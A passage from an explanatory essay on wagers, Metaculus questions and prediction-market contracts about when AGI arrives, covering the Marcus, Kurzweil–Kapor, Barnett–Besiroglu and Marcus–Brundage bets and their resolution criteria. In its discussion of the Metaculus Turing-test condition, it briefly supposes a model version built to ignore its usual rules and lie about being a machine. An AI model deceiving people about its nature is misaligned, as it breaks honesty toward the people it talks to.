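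This hasn't protected Marcus much, because AI has become good at the expert tasks. In June 2022, Astral Codex Ten read the Metaculus forecasts as favoring Musk and said that anyone with a spare $500,000 could expect to make money by betting against Marcus. By January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed a 96 per cent chance that AI would achieve more than two of the five tasks before 2030.

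The "single system" condition probably wouldn't help Marcus either. Anthropic used a general-purpose model for Fermat's Last Theorem, and Bai and colleagues ran theirs through an ordinary coding tool. Marcus and Musk might still argue about whether dozens of copies of one model, working together, are a single system. But if Musk had taken the bet, he would be the favorite to win it, with three years to go.

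Passing three of the tasks wouldn't necessarily mean that AGI had arrived, even by Marcus's own standards, because a system could do so and still lack the long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, require. Ben Goertzel endorsed the tests in suitably modest terms in 2022. According to Wadhwa and Marcus, he tweeted that they would signify real progress.

### The million-dollar offer

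Musk made a bolder forecast in an April 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025, as Chris Morris reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (2024). Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it. Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million moments later.

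The terms were much better for Marcus than in 2022, when Musk needed AI to do only three things out of five. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus took the new forecast to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work any human can do. To win, he and Hankejh would have to find just one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI couldn't. Marcus thought there might be millions. He listed some tasks that he doubted AI would manage in time, from writing legal briefs without inventing cases to making breakfast in a random kitchen. Several of them, such as riding a mountain bike through a forest, are hardly intellectual work.

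Musk's words allow a weaker reading, in which AI could be smarter than any one human and still do some jobs worse than specialists, just as the smartest person alive would lose to specialists in most fields. Marcus based his stronger interpretation partly on similar but slightly clearer remarks that Musk had made on Joe Rogan's podcast in March. Musk further supported that interpretation in October, when he said that AI might be able to do anything any human can do "within the next year or two". According to Mind Matters, Marcus replied that his million-dollar offer still stood.

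Musk didn't take this offer either. The Wall Street Journal asked his staff about it and got no reply. In a prediction market that one of Marcus's readers set up, 93 per cent, Marcus included, thought Musk wouldn't accept. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025, with less than six months left, Musk presented his company's new model, Grok 4, as the smartest in the world.

Under Marcus's interpretation, he would have won easily. In late 2025, even the best AI agent failed almost all of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. His list also included learning the basics of almost any new video game within a few minutes or hours. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, almost three months after Musk's date, the leading models scored close to zero on its unfamiliar games.

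## What other wagers on AI showed about fixing criteria

Musk never answered Marcus, so it is unknown whether they could have agreed on a judge, or on which novels and kitchen to use for the tests. Other pairs have agreed on terms for a bet, which required them to specify several things that a forecaster can leave vague.

Suppose Ann says that AI will soon be able to do a bookkeeper's job, and Ben doubts it. Before they can bet, they need a claim they both understand, such as "an AI will keep a small company's books for a year". They also need resolution criteria (for example, an outside accountant finds no more errors than in the year before), a deadline, odds, a judge and a way of paying. Ann has to replace "soon" with a date, and writing it down may make her realize that she expects it to take longer than she had implied.

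The odds put a number on her confidence. If Ann risks an amount L to win an amount W, and thinks her chance of winning is p, she can expect to gain pW − (1 − p)L. This is zero when:

p = L ÷ (L + W)

A bettor's break-even probability is the amount risked divided by the amount risked plus the amount to be won. If Ann risks $300 to win $100 from Ben, hers is 300/400, or 75 per cent, and his is 25 per cent. They can both like the bet without disagreeing much. If Ann thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of winning and Ben thinks she has a 60 per cent chance, each expects to make money, even though Ben thinks he will probably lose.

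The main argument for betting in public is that people can otherwise make bold forecasts without risking anything. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who study AI progress, made this argument when they challenged people who expected AGI within a few years. They put up $1,000 in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* but gave no reasons for their own view. Some readers called this unhelpful. Barnett replied that few people would offer bets if every bet had to come with an essay. That's fair, but it also means that onlookers can learn from a bet how confident someone is without learning why.

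### Twenty-four hours of interviews

The oldest of the well-known AI bets is still open. In 2002 Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the winner chooses which charity receives the money.

Turing had not fixed how long the questioning should last or how skilled the judges should be. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, fills in most of the gaps. Each trial has three judges and four candidates: one computer and three people whom the judges don't know, even by reputation. Every judge exchanges text messages with every candidate for two hours, which adds up to 24 hours of interviews. The candidates may all invent life stories. Each judge then labels each candidate human or machine,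 and ranks the four from least to most human. The computer passes if it meets both of these conditions:

- At least two of the three judges label it human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

The ranking guards against generous judges, who might label all four candidates human while finding the computer clearly the least convincing.

The rules still don't specify how many of a session's three or more trials the computer must pass. A computer with an even chance of passing each trial would pass at least one of three 87.5 per cent of the time, but all three only 12.5 per cent of the time.

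A committee would have to settle this. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and they choose the third member together. The committee writes the detailed procedures, but it can change the general rules only if they prove inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to what Turing intended. This is sensible for a 27-year bet, since nobody in 2002 could have foreseen every question. The definition of "human" already needs interpretation, because it excludes anyone whose intelligence a machine has enhanced, including through "the use of an external computer". A committee would probably take this to mean that judges and human candidates can't consult an AI during the interviews, though read literally it might exclude everyone who uses a search engine.

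The rules have already been useful. In 2014 the organizers of a contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Although Kurzweil stood to gain by agreeing, he found the program lacking and posted a transcript of a conversation with it. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a computer really passed.

Much better evidence now comes from the experiments in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen had participants chat with a person and a model at the same time, usually for five minutes, and then decide which was the person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73 per cent of the time when its instructions gave it a character to play, and 36 per cent of the time when they did not. They picked ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s,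 23 per cent of the time, slightly more often than OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a separate replication, the conversations lasted 15 minutes.

Kapor could reasonably say that this isn't the test he bet on. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that earlier short experiments showed success only at a very simple version of the test, at which people also do badly. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, points out that fooling many ordinary people doesn't mean fooling a trained judge. The bet gives judges two hours with each candidate, while most of Jones and Bergen's participants had five minutes for both. The committee can also choose judges who know how language models tend to fail.

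Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test and what passing would show. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) sorts them into those who think the models have passed and are therefore showing signs of intelligence, those who think they have passed but are not intelligent, and those who think they haven't passed. Kurzweil and Kapor can settle their bet without resolving this dispute because they agreed between themselves on what would count as passing.

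In November 2025, 525 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning, which seems about right. His biggest problem may be finding a system that someone has prepared for the test. A model that answers hard questions instantly and never makes a typing mistake would be easy to identify as a machine. Bergen says the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system is, so Kapor could win even if AI had by then overtaken people at nearly everything else.

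### Seven milestones

Barnett and Besiroglu based their bet on published results rather than conversation. In April 2022 a post on LessWrong had given AI a more than 30 per cent chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. It urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk, to sound the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu thought the post greatly overstated the danger. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet that AI would reach no more than one of them by January 2026, at even odds, or by January 2030, at three to one in their favor.

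Two people accepted. A forum member called Tomás B. took the 2026 bet, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, risking $1,500 to win $500.

| Milestone | Barnett's later assessment | By January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing already scores 25%, and results were improving fast | Met |
| More than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine | Met |
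| More than 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass all the checks | Met |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Others had probably exaggerated how hard this was | Met |
| A single training run using $1 billion of computing, or more than 10³⁰ operations | Likely in time if computing kept doubling every six months | Hard to verify |
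| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at close to human speed | Still difficult | Not met |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Many people drive further than that in a lifetime | Not met |

Nobody formally judged the milestones, so the entries in the last column follow the usual reading of the evidence. The computing milestone is the most doubtful because AI companies seldom publish the cost of a training run. The Olympiad milestone is the clearest. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) notes that models reached gold-medal standard in 2025 and several systems got perfect scores in July 2026.

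Barnett and Besiroglu had written their criteria with some care. The dish-handling robot had to make errors on fewer than 1 per cent of its runs, and a video counted only if viewers could work out the failure rate and the time it took to stack at least ten dishes. If the two sides disagreed, they would email the lead researcher. This precision helped in March 2023, when Britain announced £900 million for supercomputing and a reader told Barnett that he might be about to lose. Barnett answered that the bet concerned the cost of one training run, not the machine, and that the post explained how to calculate that cost.

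They had written careful criteria without closely examining the events they were betting on. Barnett had thought MATH was a very hard test, partly because its creators said so and partly because the best score was only 6.9 per cent. That score had come from a version of GPT-2, a small model that was already three years old. Two months after the offer, Google's Minerva model scored more than 50 per cent. Barnett then downloaded the problems and found that a large share needed little more than putting numbers into a formula.

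Barnett now put his chances at about 50 per cent for the 2026 bet and 25 per cent for the 2030 bet. These matched his break-even probabilities, so both bets now had an expected value of zero for him. When someone offered him a second bet with a replacement for MATH, he declined, saying he had been too careless the first time.

Barnett's error was a common one. One reader pointed out that ordinary people score only about 35 per cent on MMLU, so 80 per cent on every subject is impressive even with four answers to choose from. Another, who worked on robots, predicted that AI would not pass any of the four tests in the table even by 2030, though he didn't want to bet money on it. Barnett discovered his error sooner because he had bet publicly.

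Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He had not strictly lost, because although GPT-4 averaged 86.4 per cent on MMLU, OpenAI hadn't shown that it exceeded 80 per cent on all 57 subjects. Barnett thought he would very probably lose eventually, and that any win would be on a technicality. One of the winners took the money but reserved the right to return it if AI progress turned out to be slower after all. Besiroglu did not concede until 23 December.

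### What the odds tested

Readers had complained from the start that the bet didn't test the claim it was meant to answer. The LessWrong post put the chance of dangerous AI at somewhat more than 30 per cent, but Helm-Burger, who risked $1,500 to win $500, needed to be 75 per cent sure that at least two milestones would be met. Someone could therefore agree with the whole post and still turn down the bet.

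Barnett answered that the milestones were far easier than AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30 per cent chance should give a much higher chance to two of them being met.

How much higher depends on what that person expected if the post was wrong. Suppose dangerous AI had a 30 per cent chance of arriving and was certain to reach at least two milestones on the way. Let q be the chance that at least two would be reached if it did not arrive. The total chance is then 0.3 + 0.7q. This reaches 75 per cent only if q is at least 64 per cent, so a believer who put q at 50 per cent would have been right to refuse the 2030 bet. For the even-odds 2026 bet, q had to be at least 29 per cent, and in practice somewhat higher, because the post's 30 per cent covered the years up to 2029 and some of that chance fell after the bet's deadline.

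The readers' objection is therefore correct for the 2030 bet and has some force against the 2026 one. Barnett's own forecast also supports it. When he announced the 2030 bet, he put his chance of losing at more than 50 per cent, but he took the bet because he needed only a 25 per cent chance of winning. He and his opponent both thought the milestones would probably be reached, yet they bet against each other, much as Ann and Ben did.

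A direct bet on the original claim would have set the odds between the two sides' probabilities for it. Say the believer gives it 30 per cent and the doubter 5 per cent. If the believer risks $150 to win $850, the break-even probability is 15 per cent. By their own estimates, the believer can expect to gain $150 and the doubter $100. But no judge could look up whether AI had reached "extremely dangerous levels of capability", and if it had, there might be nobody able to collect. Barnett and Besiroglu replaced the disputed claim with milestones they could check, and had to guess how those milestones related to the claim.

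They had guessed badly, so the result was hard to interpret. After Barnett conceded, a reader told him that he should now accept the post's forecast, which the bet was meant to test. Barnett said that depended on what AGI meant. If it meant scoring very highly on college exams, his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025. If it meant radically transforming human life, the date had moved from about 2070 to 2047. The terms of the bet didn't mention AGI, so they couldn't settle which definition he should use.

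### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus and Miles Brundage dealt with this problem by agreeing in advance that success on eight of ten listed tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Under their bet, dated 30 December 2024, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

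Brundage needed about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even (20,000/22,000), which is extremely high for a forecast three years ahead. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave him a 17 per cent chance. At that probability, fair odds would have had Brundage risking $2,000 to win nearly $10,000. Marcus needed only a 9 per cent chance to break even, and he and Brundage later added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's views from the odds, which reflect Brundage's confidence.

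Each man also promised to donate his stake whoever wins, with the winner choosing the charity. This makes the 91 per cent harder to interpret. If Brundage would have given the $20,000 to his favorite charity anyway, he is risking that charity's $20,000 to win it another $2,000, and the figure is right. If he thinks Marcus's charity would be nearly as good, he has much less to lose and could sensibly take the bet with less confidence.

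Four of the tasks come from Marcus's offer to Musk: the film, the novel, the code and the proofs. The other six are:

- writing engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the standard of those in the *New York Times*, without inventing facts
- learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solving original puzzles in it
- writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
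- writing Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction
- writing Oscar-caliber screenplays
- making paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries that deserve a Nobel prize

AI has to do the last three with little or no human involvement.

The terms cover much that the letter to Musk left open. A panel that both sides accept will decide, and it can take months and consult anyone it likes. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, though developers may adapt a system to a task to some extent. AI must be able to do each task at modest cost, for which Marcus and Brundage suggest about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Nobody needs to have used AI to do the tasks by the deadline if the judges conclude that it was feasible. This protects Brundage from losing just because no company expected to profit from a task such as writing obituaries, but it also means the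 judges may have to rule on whether AI could do something it has never done.

The proof task changed after Daniel Litt raised concerns, but one number in it is still undecided. A paper may rely on results that are a certain number of pages of reading away from existing formal libraries, and the two men left that number "TBA".

Readers of Marcus and Brundage found other gaps. One noticed that the terms don't mention repeatability, so a single lucky success might be enough. For example, a system that invents a case in one of every three briefs would still have a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one clean brief in three attempts. Another reader observed that 10,000 lines can be a trivial program or a very difficult one, depending on the language and the job. A third asked how a machine should answer questions about a film on which careful viewers disagree. Marcus replied that he isn't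 a judge, but that if he were, he would accept an answer that set out the considerations on each side.

These are good reasons to give the judges discretion, which is more useful than extra rules when an unexpected case comes up. But discretion also means that neither side can tell in advance how the panel will rule on a borderline case, and there may be several.

Other readers thought the list demanded far more than AGI. Hardly anyone could write a Pulitzer-caliber novel, let alone a screenplay and a Nobel-caliber discovery as well. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* repeated the complaint in September 2026, when Marcus cited the ten tasks against a new claim of AGI. The rule of eight lets a system fail two tasks, but it must still succeed at the books, the screenplays or the discoveries. Eight successes would therefore be excellent evidence of general ability,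 but we would learn very little from seven about whether AI had reached the level of an ordinary adult.

### Evidence on the six newer tasks

Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor judged him correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such forecasts. AI could perhaps answer questions about a novel, but it couldn't do four of the tasks. That verdict is now a year old, and nobody seems to have published a test of all ten tasks under the bet's conditions.

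The best evidence comes from video games. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The best models have since mastered its games, at least when their reasoning is preserved. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $19,000, far below the bet's suggested limit.

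But the ARC games are short, and players can take as long as they like over each move. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it. Newer models may do better, and the bet requires only the basics of a game. Today's best systems would probably pass if the judges chose slow, puzzle-like games, but it is much more doubtful that they would pass on fast action games.

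The biographies and legal briefs should be achievable. A system with access to a library can check each fact or case before citing it, and a short obituary doesn't require great originality. A few hundred examples would show whether it can do this reliably.

There is less reason to expect prize-winning books by the deadline. *Hurtling through 2026* sets a related test in which a model must turn a one-paragraph prompt into either an original text adventure with ten hours of excellent play or a visual novel better than an admired existing one. Like the Pulitzer test, this requires a long piece of fiction that stays good throughout. In the summer of 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* judged that AI clearly could not yet do this, and two leading models gave the same assessment. One of Marcus and Brundage's readers suggested mixing AI manuscripts with unfamiliar award-winning ones and asking judges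 to sort them, which would be much better than arguing about the word "caliber".

Scientific discovery now looks like Brundage's best chance among the three hardest tasks. Perfect Olympiad scores don't help him, because people already know the answers to Olympiad problems. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is clearly a discovery. The judges would still have to decide whether a mathematical result counts as scientific, whether it shifts a paradigm and how much people contributed. Human involvement would exclude AlphaFold, whose developers shared a Nobel prize in 2024.

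If the judges accept one of the three hardest tasks and reject the other two, AI must do all seven of the rest. With an independent 90 per cent chance at each, it would do all seven only 48 per cent of the time. The chances aren't independent, since a better model is better at most of the tasks, so the true figure would be higher. Brundage's chances look much better than the 17 per cent forecasters gave him at the start, but they are probably still well below 91 per cent.

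### The limits of betting

A bet on AGI has an awkward feature that a bet on a horse race doesn't. If Helm-Burger had been right about AI and nobody had conceded early, he might have collected his $500 in a world where money mattered much less, because AI had made everyone rich or because everyone was dead. Let d be the value of a dollar in the world where the bettor wins, compared with its value in the world where the bettor loses. The break-even probability becomes:

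p = L ÷ (L + dW)

If d is 1, Helm-Burger's break-even is the original 75 per cent. If a dollar would be worth half as much after he won, the break-even rises to 86 per cent, and if it would be worth a tenth as much, to 97 per cent. Even with no change in the value of money, he stood to make 33 per cent in a little under eight years, or less than 4 per cent a year. One reader pointed out that an index fund would probably do better.

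Helm-Burger said he didn't mind, because he wanted to show he took his beliefs seriously and because the milestones could be reached well before anything drastic happened. Bettors who do mind can have the doubter pay first. The economist Bryan Caplan gave money up front to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and Yudkowsky will repay it with winnings if the world is still here on 1 January 2030.

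Suppose the doubter gives the believer $100 now and is due $200 back in eight years. If there is a catastrophe, the believer never repays it. Ignoring interest, the believer breaks even if the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent. But the bet is also a loan at about 9 per cent a year, as some of Barnett and Besiroglu's readers noticed. A believer who can borrow from a bank at 6 per cent would owe about $159 after eight years, and wouldn't have to repay the bank after a catastrophe either. The doubter also has to trust that someone who expects a catastrophe will keep $200 in reserve. Having the doubter pay first works best between people who care more about the public record than about the return.

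The person who drafts an offer also has an advantage, because they pick the events, the odds and the date, so refusing an offer proves very little. Few people took Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, although the terms turned out to be very generous to anyone who did, and one reader wondered whether those who talked about imminent AGI really believed in it. Perhaps some didn't, but others may have disliked the odds, preferred the index fund or never looked at the benchmarks. Musk's silence is also weak evidence of what he believed.

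Drafting a bet's terms helps only someone who understands the events being bet on, as Barnett and Besiroglu learned. Kurzweil and Kapor limited the drafter's advantage by giving each side a seat on the committee, and Marcus and Brundage did so by requiring judges acceptable to both. Neither arrangement gives anyone outside the bet a say. If the panel rules for Brundage in 2028, $22,000 will go to charities he has chosen, but a researcher who thinks AGI requires a body or a lasting memory will have no reason to accept the verdict.

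## Forecasting questions and prediction markets on AGI

Two people with a bet on AGI can talk to each other when a term turns out to be unclear. Forecasters on Metaculus have only the written question, and by the second half of 2026 about 1,800 of them had answered the older of the site's two main questions about AGI. The question's author, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, requires one system to do four things:

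1. reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver prize in the Loebner contest, a competition for chatbots
2. score at least 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too narrow", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to
3. reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages
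4. learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

The question describes all four criteria as easy for a typical college-educated person to meet. That is odd for the third, which requires an SAT score at the 75th percentile, because three quarters of the students who take the test score lower.

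An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, had the same four conditions but called any system that met them an AGI. Metaculus later changed the headline to "weakly general AI" and added a stricter question about "general AI". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of its conditions. A single system must:

1. pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask it
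2. control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions
3. average at least 90 per cent on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet
4. solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, the programming test from the same bet, at the first attempt

These tasks need only be possible for some people. The Turing test and the model car each require only one successful demonstration, whereas Metaculus' question about a robot cook allows at most one failed dish in a hundred.

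Both questions were still open at the time of the most recent Metaculus forecasts below. The dates are medians, and the ranges in brackets cover the middle half of each forecast.

| | Late October 2025 | March 2026 | Between July and October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 17 October 2027 | Not available | 3 September 2027 (23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029) |
| General AI | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) | September 2032 | 8 November 2030 (26 March 2028 to October 2036) |

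In about a year, the median for the stricter question moved two and a half years closer, while the median for the easier one moved by six weeks. In late 2025, The Information reported that traders on Manifold thought AGI equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. Forecast dates for "AGI" that winter included 2027, 2033 and 2036.

### Why the easier question is still open

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four easier conditions as met, leaving only the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT.

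Those are three different models, but the Metaculus question requires a single system, integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or to say what it sees while playing the game. This excludes a program that passes each task to a different specialist program. The rule was a serious obstacle in 2020, when chatbots and game-playing programs had little in common. It is a smaller one now that a single model can chat, read an exam page and play a game from screenshots, but someone still has to give all four tests to the same model.

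The rule also wouldn't exclude a model trained specially for these four tasks. Such a model would be a single network and could talk about its play, but the training might have made it worse at everything else.

Two of Mollick's three passes are open to challenge. GPT-3 scored just under 90 per cent on the original Winograd schemas and well below that on WinoGrande, the larger set the question gives as an example. Later models score much higher, so this matters little. The Turing test pass is more doubtful. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this was the hardest of the four conditions because it was the only one with an opponent. The evidence that GPT-4.5 passed comes mainly from Jones and Bergen's study, which used short conversations with ordinary participants. Metaculus' administrators have indicated that they expect tougher questioning, since judges in past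 Loebner contests put Winograd schemas to the chatbots.

A judge could also ask for something that commercial models always refuse to provide. For a model to pass, its company might have to build a version that ignores the usual rules and lies about being a machine. The Loebner contest can't settle the matter either, because it last ran in 2019.

The SAT condition originally allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, which in 2020 was a sensible way to stop it from memorizing answers. But developers now train models on much of the public internet, which contains many old exams, and they rarely disclose exactly what they used. A model could easily pass the exam without anyone outside the company being able to verify that it had met the limit. Later versions of the question omit the limit.

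The remaining requirement is Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player rarely earns points, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little guidance. Specialized programs beat the game years ago, but with far more practice than the question allows. The best current models have mastered the slower games in ARC-AGI-3, but Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps. The phrase "the equivalent of" 100 hours of real-time play suggests that testers could pause the game while a model thinks, which would make it much easier, but this isn't explicit. There is also no rule against training on very similar games beforehand.

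A leading laboratory could probably settle most of this in a few weeks. The question accepts a confident and credible statement from the developers, without a public demonstration. If people disputed the statement, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author would decide by majority vote. But nobody is paid to run the four tests, and a company that can announce a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem has little to gain from announcing that its model has finished an old Atari game.

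Forecasters therefore have to predict when somebody will run the tests, as well as when AI could pass them. The resolution date is also ambiguous, because the question resolves to the first day on which the successful system "and its capabilities" are publicly described. Suppose a company releases a model in March 2027, and a hobbyist shows in May 2028 that it can explore all 24 rooms. The answer is March 2027 if a general description of the model is enough, and May 2028 if the description has to cover these particular abilities.

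Manifold has a copy of the stricter question with a partial remedy. It can resolve through a demonstration, a statement from the developers or a vote by a committee of three, whichever comes first. The committee can vote before any system has built the model Ferrari, but the result may then depend on three people's opinion of what a system could do.

Among the stricter conditions, MMLU and APPS turned out to be easier than they looked, as Barnett found after betting on them, and the robot is probably now the main obstacle. If so, the date people quote for "general AI" is largely a forecast of robot dexterity, and AI could take over most office work while the question stayed open. Others think the conditions are too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76 per cent chance that they are, though only a handful of people had traded, and the market resolves according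 to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

### The headline and the conditions

Critics say that many forecasters respond to the headline without reading the conditions. They also object to quoting the median forecast as a date for AGI, because even forecasters who read the conditions are predicting only when a system will pass four particular tests.

The usual reply to the first complaint is that forecasters earn points based on how the question resolves, so anyone who cares about their score has a reason to read the conditions. One defender of the forecasts also asked which conditions AI was supposedly going to fail to meet by the predicted dates, and a critic named the Turing test and the limit on SAT exams.

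The points are a weak incentive for a question that may stay open for decades and is scheduled to close on 1 January 2200. Metaculus also lets users list and vote on factors that might change the date, and these lists support the critics. In March 2026 the stricter question displayed eight factors, including a war over Taiwan, regulation and a collapse in funding, but none concerned robots. In October 2025 the easier question displayed five, including a joke about AI attending art school in Vienna, and none concerned Atari.

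The history of the easier question gives some support to the other side. When a trader set up Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, Metaculus' median was 18 October 2025. By that date, models were far better, yet forecasters had pushed the median back two years. They may have noticed that nobody was running the tests, or they may have been too optimistic before. At least one trader on the Manifold market had read the conditions and bet against weak AGI because of Montezuma's Revenge and the single-system rule.

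Metaculus also has questions about life five years after AGI. The median forecasts are that 39.7 per cent of the relevant US population will have jobs, compared with roughly 60 per cent now, and that the world economy will be growing by 7.4 per cent a year. Only about 30 people answered each question. A system that chats well, passes exams and assembles a model car wouldn't cause such changes by itself, so the forecasters may have been imagining something much more capable, or may expect it to follow soon afterwards. A larger group gave a median of 28 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI.

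The complaint about how people quote the forecasts is the stronger one. The question will resolve on its conditions, whatever the forecasters had in mind, and a reader who sees only "AGI: 2027" cannot know that one condition involves an Atari game.

### Contracts on what a company says

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, avoid these problems by basing their main AGI contracts on an announcement by OpenAI rather than a test of the system. Customers trade these contracts, which pay $1 if OpenAI makes the announcement and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 12 cents implies a chance of roughly 12 per cent.

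Kalshi's contract pays if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* OpenAI is also the source that verifies the outcome. In April 2026 the prices implied a 15 per cent chance of an announcement before 2027, 26 per cent before 2028 and 44 per cent before 2030. The contract's title has the same fault as the Metaculus headline, because it asks when OpenAI will achieve AGI rather than when it will announce it.

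A question that depends on a company's announcement is much easier to settle than one that depends on a set of tests. Nobody has to recruit judges or find out what was in the training data, and an announcement has a date. Metaculus had no trouble deciding that OpenAI did not claim GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release. But of the six things a definition has to specify, this kind of question specifies only the judge, which is the company that built the system.

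The price is therefore a poor guide to how capable AI will be. In June 2026, ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* showed Polymarket's contract at 12 per cent. A trader could arrive at that price by giving OpenAI a 40 per cent chance of building AGI by the deadline, a 25 per cent chance of announcing it if it does, and a 3 per cent chance of announcing it anyway if it doesn't (0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.03 ≈ 0.12). A second trader could arrive at the same price with estimates of 10, 80 and 4 per cent (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.04 ≈ 0.12). The first trader considers AGI four times as likely as the second does, but both would pay about the same price.

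The chance of an AGI announcement can also change even if the technology stays the same. For example, OpenAI lost a financial reason to declare AGI when it and Microsoft replaced the AGI trigger in their contract with fixed dates.

Insider betting is a further problem. The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from using confidential information to place bets. An executive who bets on an announcement may be able to make that announcement, while an employee who bets on the Atari game still needs the model to finish it.

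### "I do think we're there"

Someone still has to judge what counts as an announcement. According to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, the 2025 version of Polymarket's contract paid if OpenAI "or an official representative" announced that it had created an AGI. Late that year Altman said "we built AGI", which sounds very much like such an announcement. Yet in the last recorded trades a "Yes" share sold for a tenth of a cent, so traders were almost certain the contract would not pay.

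Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* had looser wording. It required only that OpenAI or a top executive "claims" to have achieved AGI, and gave Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as examples. One trader thought OpenAI couldn't declare AGI until it had made $100 billion in profit, but another replied that OpenAI only had to claim it.

In September 2026 Brockman said of AGI, "I do think we're there." TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived again again* (2026) reports that Brockman also declared the start of the "AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and that Nvidia's chief executive agreed. It isn't clear whether Kalshi or Polymarket paid anyone as a result, but both sides could use the wording of their markets to support their case.

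Brockman's sentence would almost certainly have counted under Manifold's rule if the market had run for another year. Under Polymarket's 2025 wording, a company's president is presumably an official representative, but "I do think" introduces an opinion, and he doesn't say that OpenAI has created anything. Kalshi's rule is harder to satisfy because OpenAI itself has to make the announcement. A trader holding "Yes" could point to the launch and argue that an AGI era can't begin without AGI, to which a trader holding "No" could reply that companies often announce new eras. The Nvidia chief executive's agreement is irrelevant to all three rules because he doesn't speak for OpenAI.

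Polymarket's 2025 rules named official information from OpenAI as the main source, but also allowed "a consensus of credible reporting". ClearMarket notes that the 2026 contract has several sources and no rule for choosing between them. If most newspapers reported that OpenAI had declared AGI and OpenAI then said that Brockman had been giving a personal view, traders could cite either. Polymarket settles such contracts through UMA, a system in which an approved user proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit. The outcome stands unless somebody challenges it, and if the dispute continues, the holders of UMA's digital tokens vote. In this example, they would be voting on what Brockman's sentence meant and wouldn't need to know what GPT-6 Astra can do.

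## The 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

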